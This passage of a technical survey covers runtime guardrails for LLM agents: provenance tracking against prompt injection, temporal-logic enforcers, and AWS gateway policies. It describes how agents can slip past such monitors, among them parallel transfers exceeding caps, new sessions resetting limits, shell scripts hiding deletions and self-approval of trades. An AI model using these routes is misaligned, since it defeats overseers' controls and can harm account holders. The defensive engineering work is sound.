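| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
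| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Only tools chosen from the user's request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two policies that track untrusted content stopped about the same number of attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under FORGE's policy as under the FIDES policy. This is because FORGE's policy checks individual arguments, while the FIDES policy rejects every consequential call from an untrusted context. However, Palumbo and colleagues applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which sees every tool result, without the hidden variables that keep a FIDES planner's context trusted. The table therefore compares the two policies fairly but understates what the full FIDES system can do.

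AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked every harmful call. Without those, the attack success rate was 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. In all the remaining cases, the agent's final answer mentioned a hotel that the attacker was promoting, which involved no tool call that FORGE could block.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that the earlier PCAS version raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. That figure covers policies in general, so it is weaker evidence about provenance than the AgentDojo comparison.

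FORGE's checks took a median of less than one millisecond in a customer-service test. For rate limits and deadlines, Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding time operators like those of MFOTL. Until those are added, an organisation that wants all four rules could use a graph for R3 and MonPoly for the others, or have the graph software write a `tainted` event that MonPoly reads.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces arguments more finely by adding fields to each tool's input in which the agent must state where every argument came from. It removes these fields before the tool runs. This could show whether the agent copied an address from a page or merely used it after reading the page. But an attacker may have misled the model that fills in these fields, so a guardrail should at least check that the stated source contains the value.

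For R3 alone, a list of trusted addresses tied to real lookups is the sensible starting point, because it needs no change to the agent. A graph becomes worthwhile when there are several agents, or when the list blocks too many emails that untrusted content could not have influenced. FIDES or CaMeL makes sense for a team that is building a new agent and can accept that some tasks will need a person.

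### Compromised tools, paraphrase and indirect influence

All these methods assume that the tools are trustworthy. If an attacker can edit the contact directory, `lookup_contact` returns the attacker's address with a valid provenance record. Kekatos and colleagues exclude compromised tools from their result, and Kolluri and colleagues state that FIDES and CaMeL both assume trusted tool implementations. A deployer therefore has to restrict write access to any source that the rules mark as trusted.

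Paraphrase is a minor problem for addresses but a serious one for text. If a rule forbids the agent to email the contents of patient records, a model can describe a diagnosis in new words, and string comparison will not find the match. NeuroTaint, an auditing tool introduced in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), compares meanings as well as words. Labels also still apply to paraphrased text, because they cover everything a model writes after reading the record, but they cannot show whether a particular email contains anything from it.

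Untrusted text can also influence a call without any of it appearing in the arguments. A page might lead the agent to send a confidential file to b@firm.example. If the address came from a trusted lookup, the email still complies with R3. FIDES guards against this by keeping the page out of the planning model's context, and FORGE does so by requiring that the user asked for this kind of action. A monitor that only compares values cannot detect the influence. NeuroTaint looks for it by replacing the suspect text with something neutral and checking whether the agent would still have made the call.

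Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they wrote themselves. It found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because FIDES is designed to block risky paths in advance, not to establish afterwards whether content travelled along them. NeuroTaint estimates where content came from after a run has finished, so it can help investigators trace the source of a bad email but can't stop it from being sent.

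A monitor can also lose track of where data came from when an agent saves it in one session and uses it in another. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent saves a confidential forecast in its notes and copies it into a report three days later. A monitor that starts afresh each session records only that the agent read its own notes. To enforce R3 across sessions, the software must save an address's label or source with the note and restore it when the agent reads the note.

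## Blocking, repairing or escalating a call

A guardrail enforces a rule by adding the pending call to the trace and checking the result, and it runs the call only if there is no violation. Refusing calls is enough to enforce R1 to R4, but not duties such as notifying a record's owner after a deletion. Several systems built for agents refuse calls based on history, and they make agents much more compliant in tests, but most of them cannot add up amounts or check the time.

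### Choosing a response

At minute 30 of the running trace, the agent tries to transfer 2,000 from account A, which has 1,000 left under its cap. The guardrail can block the call and return the reason to the agent, cut the amount to 1,000, hold the call for a person to decide, or end the run.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which lets each rule specify whether to block a call, redirect it to a safe alternative or escalate it to a person. Blocking is the default. When a call is blocked, the agent receives a message with the rule's identifier, a short explanation and any required next step, such as checking the refund policy first. ContrAgent also removes the blocked call and its counter updates from the trace, so the call does not count towards a limit.

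Changing a call is riskier than refusing it. If a payment is cut from 2,000 to 1,000, it may not settle the invoice, and an agent that doesn't know about the change will carry on as if it had paid the full amount. The result should therefore show what actually ran, and the owner should approve each kind of change in advance.

While a person decides whether to allow a call, other calls may run, so the guardrail should evaluate the call again when the answer arrives. The owner must also decide whether an approved exception counts towards the limit. If someone approves the transfer at minute 30 and it counts, account A's total becomes 6,000. R1 then blocks every further transfer from A, however small, until the transfer from minute 5 leaves the window at minute 1445.

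### What refusal can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider characterised the policies that a monitor can enforce by stopping a run. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as the safety properties that an automaton can recognise as events occur. That excludes rules such as "every complaint eventually gets a reply".

A guardrail still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it cannot stop time from passing. "Delete a customer's data within 30 days of a request" is a safety property, since a violation is certain once the deadline passes without deletion. But refusing calls cannot prevent that violation, and halting the agent makes it more likely.

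Software that can insert events can meet such deadlines. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues judge these enforcers by two standards. An enforcer is sound if every trace it produces satisfies the policy, and transparent if it never changes a trace that already does. They prove that only safety properties can have a transparent enforcer. If a policy requires a reply to every complaint but sets no deadline, an enforcer could guarantee the reply by sending it itself, but it would sometimes interfere with an agent that was going to reply later.

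### Acting just before a deadline

WhyEnf, a tool by Hublet and colleagues, enforces MFOTL policies by suppressing and causing events. The user first sorts the events by what the software can control. In one example, WhyEnf can suppress the use of personal data and cause its deletion, but can only observe consents and deletion requests. WhyEnf can respond before a suppressable action, after an event it can only observe, and before each clock tick.

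The last of these handles deadlines. Suppose a user requests deletion on day 10 and the policy allows 30 days. WhyEnf stores the obligation and recalculates the remaining time each day. If the data still exists on day 40, WhyEnf causes the deletion before the clock moves to day 41. If the system deletes the data on day 20, WhyEnf does nothing.

WhyEnf accepts only formulas that it can enforce, and like MonPoly it decides this from the formula's form. These are some of the conditions:

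- To make `A and B` true, it must be able to make both parts true. To make it false, controlling one part is enough.
- It cannot change the past, so it can neither cause nor suppress `previous A`.
- A duty to do something "eventually" needs an upper time limit.
- Within one policy, it can suppress or cause events of a given name, but not both.

R4 passes the check because WhyEnf can suppress an unapproved deletion. But R4 and the 30-day rule together fail the last condition, because R4 requires suppressing `delete` and the 30-day rule requires causing it. If nobody has approved the deletion by the deadline, the system has to break one of the rules. Using a different event name for the system's own deletions would satisfy the check, but only by exempting those deletions from R4.

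The check can also suggest which events to make controllable, but its suggestions need review. One test policy allows data use only after consent or a claimed legal ground. If WhyEnf cannot suppress the use, the check suggests making the use suppressable, or making consent or the legal ground causable. If consent is causable, the software could satisfy the formula by recording consent that nobody gave. A deployer should therefore mark consents and approvals as events that WhyEnf can only observe.

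The arguments of caused events need similar care. If a policy requires only that the agent notify *someone*, the published algorithm sets the recipient to 0, so the formula should take the recipient from the event that created the duty.

### Enforcing data-protection rules

Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on seven rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, using a real system's log of 5,630 events over 515 days. WhyEnf could enforce six of the rules. The seventh required the system to eventually use all the data it collected, and WhyEnf could suppress uses but not cause them. Another rule required eventual deletion with no time limit, so the researchers enforced a stricter version with a deadline.

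They had no access to the live system, so they replayed the log at increasing speeds. At 400,000 times the original speed, a day lasts about 0.2 seconds. WhyEnf kept up on all six rules at an average of 51 events per second, with a maximum latency of 96 milliseconds. On the slowest rule, the average latency was 20 milliseconds. The 30-day deletion rule was much easier, with a maximum latency of 19 milliseconds at 632 events per second. EnfPoly, an earlier tool that cannot act ahead of a deadline, never took more than about a millisecond on the two rules it could enforce.

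These times are short enough for an agent whose deadlines are in minutes. However, the interval between clock ticks must also cover the system's own processing and a round trip to the enforcer. The published version of WhyEnf has no sums or counts, so it cannot enforce R1.

### Making the model write another call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still generating a call. Its rules can require one call to come before or after another, compare the calls' arguments, use earlier outputs and query a tool's current state. In a retail example, the agent may fetch an order only after it has successfully looked up the user who owns that order.

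Agent-C translates the rules, the trace and the pending call into first-order logic, then uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. An agent may open a file that it must later close, because the closing call could still come. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether the run can end there.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind a rejected call to the tool's name and sample again, with a penalty against repeating the violation. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts again. Using the small model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C completed 42.1% of retail tasks with rewinding and 36.5% with reprompting.

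Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays a customer. "Completed" in the table means the agent finished the task without breaking the policy.

| Model and tasks | Followed the policy, without / with Agent-C | Completed, without / with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% / 100% | 25.5% / 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% / 100% | 17.3% / 35.8% |
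| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% / 100% | 71.0% / 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 100% | 38.0% / 42.8% |

The Agent-C evaluation also includes 17 tasks per domain in which the user asks for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail tasks without Agent-C and in none of them with it.

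The design should produce perfect compliance, because no call runs until the solver has accepted it, but perfect compliance does not show that the rules capture the whole written policy. The completion rates are more informative, and they improved only a little for the stronger models. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports an overall rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Part of any such gain comes from how completion was defined, since a finished task counted as a failure if the agent broke a rule along the way.

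Agent-C also makes tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds for the unrestricted agent.

### Refusing without blocking legitimate work

ContrAgent checks finished calls, so it works with any model. Its rules use LTL over facts that ordinary code computes, such as whether an argument matches a pattern or how often the agent has called a tool. Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract can assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that refunds stay within the authorised amount. If the authorisation is invalid, the report attributes the failure to the service instead of the agent.

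Xiao and colleagues tested live agents on SOPBench, where each task has an explicit operating procedure that permits or forbids the goal. They ran 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 seconds |
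| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks when the procedure had one or two constraints, but only 18% when it had ten or more. With ContrAgent, the completion rate was at least 77% in every group. On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent stopped 98% of forbidden tasks and prompting stopped 45%. But the weaker agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks under ContrAgent, since a guardrail doesn't give an agent the skill to finish them.

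SOPBench is strong evidence that refusals need not prevent much legitimate work, because the agents ran live and could respond to each refusal. Xiao and colleagues' result on AgentDojo is weaker evidence of this. ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across recorded runs from 22 models, but a recording cannot show what an agent would have done after the first block. The researchers also took each task's legitimate recipients partly from its reference solution, which a deployer would not have.

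### Enforcing the rules in skill documents

Many agents now load skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that often state their own rules in plain language. VIGIL uses a language model to translate these rules into a small formal language, and a solver then checks whether the agent's run satisfies them.

The language has six basic forms, including "never A", "A only after B" and "B must follow A". A shared variable can link the two events, as in "delete x only after approve x", which is R4 without its time limit. Because a trace is finite, VIGIL can replace "some earlier event" with a list of alternatives, one for each earlier event, and Z3 checks the resulting formula. If the check fails, Z3 also identifies a minimal set of conditions that could not hold, which points to the offending call.

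Li, Chen and colleagues labelled 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a skill's rules and 80 did not.

| System | Violating runs detected, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's errors came from outside the solver. In one harmless run, the translation had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged a single rescheduled event. In another run, the agent called a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. VIGIL missed this because the trace recorded only the call to the script.

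VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per trace on average, including 4.05 for the translation and 0.27 for the solver check. A deployer could save most of that time by caching the translated rules, which a person could also review.

The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skill bundles, with external commands replaced by logging stubs. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. In a Databricks bundle, one skill required the agent to stop if the command-line tool was out of date, but this check was missing from the skills that ran the commands. The version check failed, and the agent went ahead anyway.

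### When blocking makes an agent worse

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares different responses to the same violations. Its rules cover the order, arguments and number of calls, and can range over values that appear in the trace. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is the share of the total weight held by the rules it didn't break, so a run that breaks one of four equally weighted rules scores 0.75. AgentLTL blocks a call in advance only if the call would cause a violation that no later event could repair.

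In one experiment, seven models were given multi-step procedures with synthetic arithmetic tools, and each model was run 360 times per setting. "Block and warn" refuses a call but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. "Soft block" never lets the call through and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance without enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
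|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn helped five of the seven models. Three models scored lower under soft block than with no enforcement, because ending a run also prevents the agent from completing the remaining required steps. Block and warn is unsuitable for a guardrail on payments, though, since an agent could get around R1 by repeating the call. A better compromise is to keep refusing the call, let the agent try something else, and involve a person after a few failures.

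Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a training reward, together with rewards for correct answers and for following the reference sequence of calls. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and its accuracy from 7.7% to 46.2% on two kinds of procedure absent from training. They trained only this small model. A better-trained agent would trigger the guardrail less often, but training cannot replace the check before each call.

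### Which systems can add and tell the time

Most of these systems would need extra code to enforce R1 or the one-hour limit in R4.

| System | Matches values across calls | Counts | Sums | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhyEnf | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Agent-C | Yes | No built-in operator | No built-in operator | No |
| ContrAgent | Against stored values | Per session | Only tokens used | Time since an event |
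| VIGIL | Yes | No | No | No, only distance in events |
| AgentLTL | Yes | Per run | Only with custom code | No, only distance in steps |
| Maris | Yes, through MonPoly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ContrAgent supports clock time in its software but not in its formal model. Agent-C could get R1's total from a function that reads a tool's state, much as an application could pass a total to Cedar.

Maris, the multi-agent system by Cui and colleagues that calls MonPoly, can in principle use sums and time windows, but its published test was much smaller than those of the other agent systems. For R1 to R4, a deployer could use MonPoly to reach the verdict and ContrAgent's method to explain refusals.

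### What agents do after a refusal

A clear explanation does not guarantee that the agent will recover. In SOPBench's healthcare domain, ContrAgent lowered the completion rate for permitted tasks from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss to agents that received the explanation and could have tried again, but didn't.

If the guardrail refuses `delete(r7)`, the agent may also try to remove the same record with a script or shell command. VIGIL's missed archive run shows how a script can hide a deletion. R4 therefore has to cover every tool that can delete records, or the agent should not have access to any deletion tools it doesn't cover.

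Agents can also follow a rule without fulfilling its purpose. For tasks that need the customer's confirmation, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records the confirmation in the trace and does nothing else. A rule that checks only for this call would pass even if the agent made the call without asking the customer. For R4, the approval event should come from a system the agent cannot operate.

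Blocking a call halfway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and R1 then blocks the payment for the replacement. Every call that ran complied with the rules, but the customer has no flight. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and that the right response depends on the use. VIGIL's design lets a deployment restore a sandbox to its last checkpoint, but that cannot undo an email or a payment. It is safer to check the payment before cancelling the flight, or to offer one tool that either cancels the flight and pays for the replacement or does neither.

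A rule that seems reasonable can also be disruptive when enforced. On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues found that 97–99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Enforcing that rule would have interrupted almost all of those runs. Rules can also contradict each other and leave the agent with no permitted action, so ContrAgent checks its contracts for conflicts before using them.

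### Duties that the agent leaves undone

If an agent deletes a record and never notifies the owner, most of these systems can only report the failure. VIGIL checks such duties when the run ends, and AgentLTL leaves them to scoring after the run. Agent-C ends the run with an error. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session and records a violation if it still does not act. A stricter ContrAgent rule can require the notification as the next action and block all other actions, but the agent can still stop without sending it.

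A different design can often avoid the problem. A single tool could delete the record and send the notification, so the agent cannot do one without the other. Or the guardrail could block the deletion until a notification is queued, and the mail system could send it once the deletion succeeds. An enforcer such as WhyEnf is worth the extra work when someone else's action triggers the duty, such as a customer's request for deletion, because the guardrail then has no agent call to block.

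## Running the monitor at a gateway

In August 2026, AWS added temporal policies to its AgentCore gateway. These policies can depend on an agent's earlier calls and can express versions of all four rules, but only within one session. The application that calls the gateway decides where a session begins. A limit that must hold for an account or a user across sessions needs a counter somewhere else.

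### How Dogwood extends Cedar

Dogwood, the language of these policies, keeps Cedar's rules, in which a condition follows `when` and checks the pending call. It adds temporal conditions, which follow `when temporal` and check the session's events. According to InfoQ, Dogwood turns each temporal condition into a field of the Cedar context and fills in that field from the event history before Cedar evaluates the policy. A running total is therefore part of the policy instead of the application's code, although Cedar's automated analysis still does not cover it.

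The operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of MFOTL. These are the closest equivalents, leaving aside whether a window includes its endpoint:

| MFOTL, times in minutes | Dogwood |
|---|---|
| `once[0,60] B` | `formerly within 1h B` |
| `A since[0,60] B` | `A since within 1h B` |
| `CNT`, `SUM` | `count`, `sum` |

AWS defines three kinds of event for each tool. The gateway records a `request` when it authorises a call, a `response` when the tool succeeds, and an `error` when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. All three contain the call's inputs, and a `response` also contains the outputs.

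Because `error` covers both denials and failures, a rule cannot separate them by the kind of event. One of AWS's examples forbids transfers for three minutes after a denied balance lookup. It would also forbid them if a policy allowed the lookup but it failed for a technical reason.

### A spending cap for each account

AWS's documented budget adds up all transfers in the session. To turn it into R1, the author has to change the window and the limit, and add a line that matches the source account. Here `transfer` stands for the tool's full name:

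```
forbid (principal, action == transfer, resource)
when temporal {
  exists (s: Long).
    (sum v for (v: Long), (i: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (transfer::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.fromAccount: context.input.fromAccount,
        input.amount: v } && tp(i)))) == s
    && s > 5000
};
```

The added line, which contains `fromAccount`, keeps only earlier transfers from the same account as the pending one, so the policy needs no grouping variable. The `tp(i)` keeps equal transfers separate, as in MonPoly. The table shows the line's effect on the running trace, with a cap of 5,000 both with and without it.

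| Minute | Pending transfer | One total for the session | One total per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, 2,000 | 2,000, allowed | 2,000, allowed |
| 10 | B, 4,000 | 6,000, denied | 4,000, allowed |
| 20 | A, 2,000 | 4,000, allowed | 4,000, allowed |
| 30 | A, 2,000 | 6,000, denied | 6,000, denied |
| 1450 | A, 2,000 | 4,000, allowed | 4,000, allowed |

Without the line, the gateway refuses a legitimate transfer from account B at minute 10.

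The documented rate limit has the same structure, with `count` in place of `sum`. It allows three transfers in five minutes. For R2, the author replaces the transfer tool with the email tool and sets the window to ten minutes.

The looked-up-account policy permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the last hour. The trusted-lookup version of R3 works the same way, permitting an email only if an earlier `lookup_contact` response contained the recipient's address. On the running trace, the email to b@firm.example passes and the one to x@outside.example fails. The policy must also permit the lookup itself, because otherwise the gateway denies it and the `response` that the rule needs never appears.

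Combining these examples can disable the looked-up-account policy. The budget is a `forbid` rule, so AWS tells authors to pair it with a plain `permit` for transfers. The looked-up-account policy is a `permit` rule, and any one `permit` is enough to allow a call. The plain `permit` therefore lets the agent transfer money to accounts it never looked up. The author should either leave out the plain `permit` or rewrite the lookup condition as a `forbid` with an exception.

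Some of AWS's other examples also contain errors. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a cap of 60,000 dollars on a trading agent's total trades, but the printed policy adds up a cost field from price lookups and never counts the trades. Another policy is meant to withdraw write access after 15 minutes without contact from the human advisor. The printed version does the reverse, permitting writes unless the advisor has made contact in the last 15 minutes.

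### Three transfers at once

Agents often issue several calls in parallel, which can defeat a cap that works for one call at a time. InfoQ repeats AWS's example of three transfers of 2,000 that arrive together under a cap of 5,000. If the policy adds up responses, all three pass and 6,000 leaves the account, because none of the transfers has finished when the gateway checks the others. If the policy adds up requests, the total reaches 6,000 at the third call, and the gateway denies it.

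Counting requests works only if the gateway records the result of each check before it starts the next. If three copies of the gateway check the three calls at the same time, and each reads the history before the others have recorded their requests, each copy counts only its own 2,000.

| Call | Earlier responses | Requests, one check at a time | Requests, overlapping checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, allowed | 2,000, allowed | 2,000, allowed |
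| Second | 0, allowed | 4,000, allowed | 2,000, allowed |
| Third | 0, allowed | 6,000, denied | 2,000, allowed |
| Money that leaves the account | 6,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

More generally, let *s* be the recorded total, *C* the cap and *v* the amount of each pending transfer. If *n* checks all read *s* before any of them records a request, every transfer passes as long as *s* + *v* is at most *C*, and the total can reach *s* + *nv*. Ten simultaneous transfers of 2,000 could move 20,000 under a cap of 5,000.

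If the gateway reads the total and records the request in one indivisible step, called an atomic check-and-record, the total after each authorised call is at most *C*. The next check starts from that total, and expiring transfers only lower it, so the cap holds however many calls arrive together. The step does not have to include running the tool, so slow transfers can still run in parallel once authorised.

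AWS allows only one authorisation request at a time per session, which prevents overlapping checks. Calls can still exceed a cap on a total calculated from tool responses, because those responses appear only after the tools have finished. The one-at-a-time limit can also slow down a busy session. If each check took 10 milliseconds, a session could authorise at most 100 calls per second. AWS therefore recommends keeping sessions narrow, but a narrow session covers less history.

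A team that builds its own gateway can use one lock for each value that the rule groups by. R1 needs a lock per account, so a transfer from account A never waits for a transfer from account B. R2 has a single count, so it needs one lock for the whole agent.

A rule that counts requests could in principle exclude transfers that later fail if it matched each error to its request. AWS's events contain a request identifier that would allow this, but it is not among the documented fields that a condition can use. Excluding reported failures is also risky, because a transfer can go through at the bank even if the tool reports a timeout.

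Usage can also temporarily exceed AWS's own token limits, for a similar reason. According to AWS, the gateway estimates a request's input tokens before forwarding it to a model, but records the actual number only after the response.

### A cool-down that never ends

Replacing responses with requests everywhere would break other rules. AWS gives the example of a cool-down that forbids a transfer if another one completed within the last minute. The rule matches on `response`. If it matched on `request`, every pending transfer would match its own event, which is zero seconds old, so the agent could never make a transfer.

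The version with responses has the parallel-call problem, since two transfers can both start before either completes. The policy can avoid both problems by counting the transfer requests in the last minute and forbidding the call if there is more than one. The count includes the current call, so the first transfer passes with a count of one, and a second within the minute fails with a count of two. The gateway does not record denied calls as requests, so repeated attempts do not extend the wait. The minute starts when the gateway authorises the transfer rather than when the transfer completes, so the policy author may want a longer window for slow transfers.

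Permissions that depend on a response have the opposite problem. AWS records a `response` shortly after the tool finishes, so an agent that looks up an account and immediately sends the transfer may get a denial. The application should wait for the lookup's result before sending the transfer.

### Limits that outlive a session

The caller supplies the session identifier in a header on each request. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway combines this identifier with the caller's authenticated identity, so two users who send the same identifier still have separate histories. On a gateway without authentication, users who send the same identifier share one history, and one user's emails can use up another's limit. A request without a session identifier fails if the gateway has temporal policies.

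Each new session identifier starts an empty history, so a caller who opens five sessions can transfer 25,000 from an account with a cap of 5,000. AWS warns that its temporal rate limits do not restrict a caller across sessions.

How easily an agent could exploit this depends on the deployment. If the agent runs on AWS's hosting, the session identifier is in a signed token that the agent's code cannot change. If the application calls the gateway directly, the application's code chooses the identifier, so an agent that can run code with the application's credentials could open new sessions.

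If the monitor loses its history, R4 becomes stricter, because the approval is no longer on record and the agent needs a new one. R1 and R2 become looser, because earlier transfers and emails no longer count. R3 becomes stricter if it requires a trusted lookup, but looser if it forbids addresses from pages the agent has read. This is another reason to prefer the trusted-lookup version of R3.

For daily budgets, AWS suggests a stable session identifier for each user, such as a hash of the user's ID. A session expires after 24 hours without activity. By then every transfer has left the 24-hour window, so the expiry cannot weaken the cap. But R1's limit applies to each account, while these identifiers are per user. If Ann and Bob can both send money from account A, each has their own history and their own allowance of 5,000.

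AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announces gateway rate limits alongside temporal policies. These rate limits do not depend on the session. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* says they can group traffic by caller, target or tool, using the caller's login token or AWS identity. They measure requests, tokens and open connections, so they cannot add up amounts of money. They also let requests through if the rate-limit service is unavailable, and AWS advises against relying on them alone for security.

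R1 therefore belongs in a service between the gateway and the bank. That service can keep one total per account and use the same atomic check-and-record. The temporal policy can stay as an earlier check that stops most violations and gives the agent a quick answer.

Besides the 24-hour limit on windows, AWS allows up to 25 temporal policies per policy engine and at most three temporal operators per policy. A trade that needs a client profile, a portfolio, a recent price and an approval could exceed the operator limit if one policy checked all four. The policy author can instead write four `forbid` rules, each with one prerequisite as its exception. The trade then runs only if all four exceptions apply and some `permit` allows it. A condition that nests more than three operators cannot always be split this way.

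### Changing a policy while agents are running

If an operator adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the engine's active sessions. The next call in an old session fails with a conflict error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. An agent that had already sent 4,000 from account A could then send another 5,000. Pending approvals also disappear, so people may have to approve the same deletions twice. An operator can reduce the damage by making changes when few agents are active, or by pausing payments for a day after changing the cap.

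AWS's reason is that the recorded history may not suit the new policies. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) examines when a monitor could switch to a new policy using only the state it has already stored. In the paper's example, a public registry has 30 days to notify users of certain actions, and a new law shortens this to 15. The monitor can always make this switch because it already had to track how long each notification had been outstanding.

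A monitor cannot always switch from a 15-day rule to a 30-day one. Once a notification is overdue, a monitor for the 15-day rule only has to store that fact, so it may be unable to tell a delay of 20 days, which the new rule allows, from one of 40. A monitor for R1 could lower the cap from 5,000 to 3,000, because both caps apply to the same stored transfers, but it could not extend the window from one day to a week, because it has already discarded the older transfers.

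Hublet and colleagues prove that a program can decide, for any two policies in past-time metric temporal logic, whether the switch is always possible. With real-valued times, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the computing time. With whole-number times, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can need memory exponential in the length of the policies. The logic has no variables over data, so the result does not cover R1 or R4. For first-order policies in MonPoly, Hublet and colleagues cite an algorithm by Yuan that handles some pairs but not every pair for which a switch is possible.

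Replaying the log through the new policy is simpler if the gateway has kept enough of it. At one transfer per second, replaying a day's log should take seconds with running totals, or about six minutes if the monitor recomputes R1's total at every transfer. Replay fails if the new policy needs a field the old log lacks, such as the recipient of each transfer.

### Trusting the event log

Dogwood's code is open source, but InfoQ reports that AWS intends the reference interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production. Dogwood's repository lists what an operator must add, including trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a retention policy. A mistake in any of these can change a verdict even if the formula is correct.

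The gateway should timestamp events itself. If its clock jumps forward by an hour, R4 only becomes stricter, because approvals expire early, but R1 becomes looser, because transfers leave the 24-hour window early. A clock that runs behind the approval system's clock can cause the reverse.

Authentication matters most for approvals. In the trading example from AWS, a trade above 25,000 dollars needs an earlier `approve_trade` response whose *input* status is "approved". Whoever calls that tool supplies the input, so an agent with access to it could approve its own trade. The policy also does not link the approval to a particular trade. A share-sale example from AWS is safer because the tool's *output* must confirm the approval, and the stock and number of shares must match.

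Tool and field names must match in the log and the policy. If someone renames `transfer` and updates the `permit` rule but not the cap, the cap matches nothing and every transfer passes. An outdated name in a prerequisite would instead block every call, which someone would notice quickly.

A log shared by several customers (tenants) must keep their events separate. Otherwise, one customer's emails can use up another's allowance. Denials can also leak information. If the monitor applies a shared spending cap and refuses a payment from a customer who has made no payments yet, that customer can infer that someone else has been spending.

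The log is sensitive because it can contain recipients, amounts and the text that tools return. AWS deletes session events older than 24 hours. An operator who needs a longer audit trail can store it separately with tighter access. The monitor only needs to check whether record names and email addresses match, so the operator can replace them with keyed hashes, which are codes that are hard to reverse without the secret key. The amounts have to stay unhashed because R1 uses their values.

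The operator also has to decide what the gateway does when the log is unavailable. The gateway should fail closed for payments and deletions, meaning it refuses them. Refusing every call would stop all agents during even a short log outage, so the operator could let harmless lookups continue. The gateway then has to add those lookups to the log later, or R3 may reject addresses that the agent looked up during the outage.

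AWS's gateway covers calls to tools, other agents and models only if the agent sends them through it. According to AWS, temporal policies do not control requests between a gateway and a hosted agent in a different AWS account or region. Any other infrastructure that requests pass through, such as a company's own servers, must forward the signed token. The safest arrangement is to give the bank and email credentials only to the gateway, so that direct calls fail.

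### Commands that hide their effects

An agent that can run shell commands is harder to monitor, because the gateway may receive a single call to run a script that then reads files and contacts servers. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor from Google DeepMind that checks the effects of each command instead of its text.

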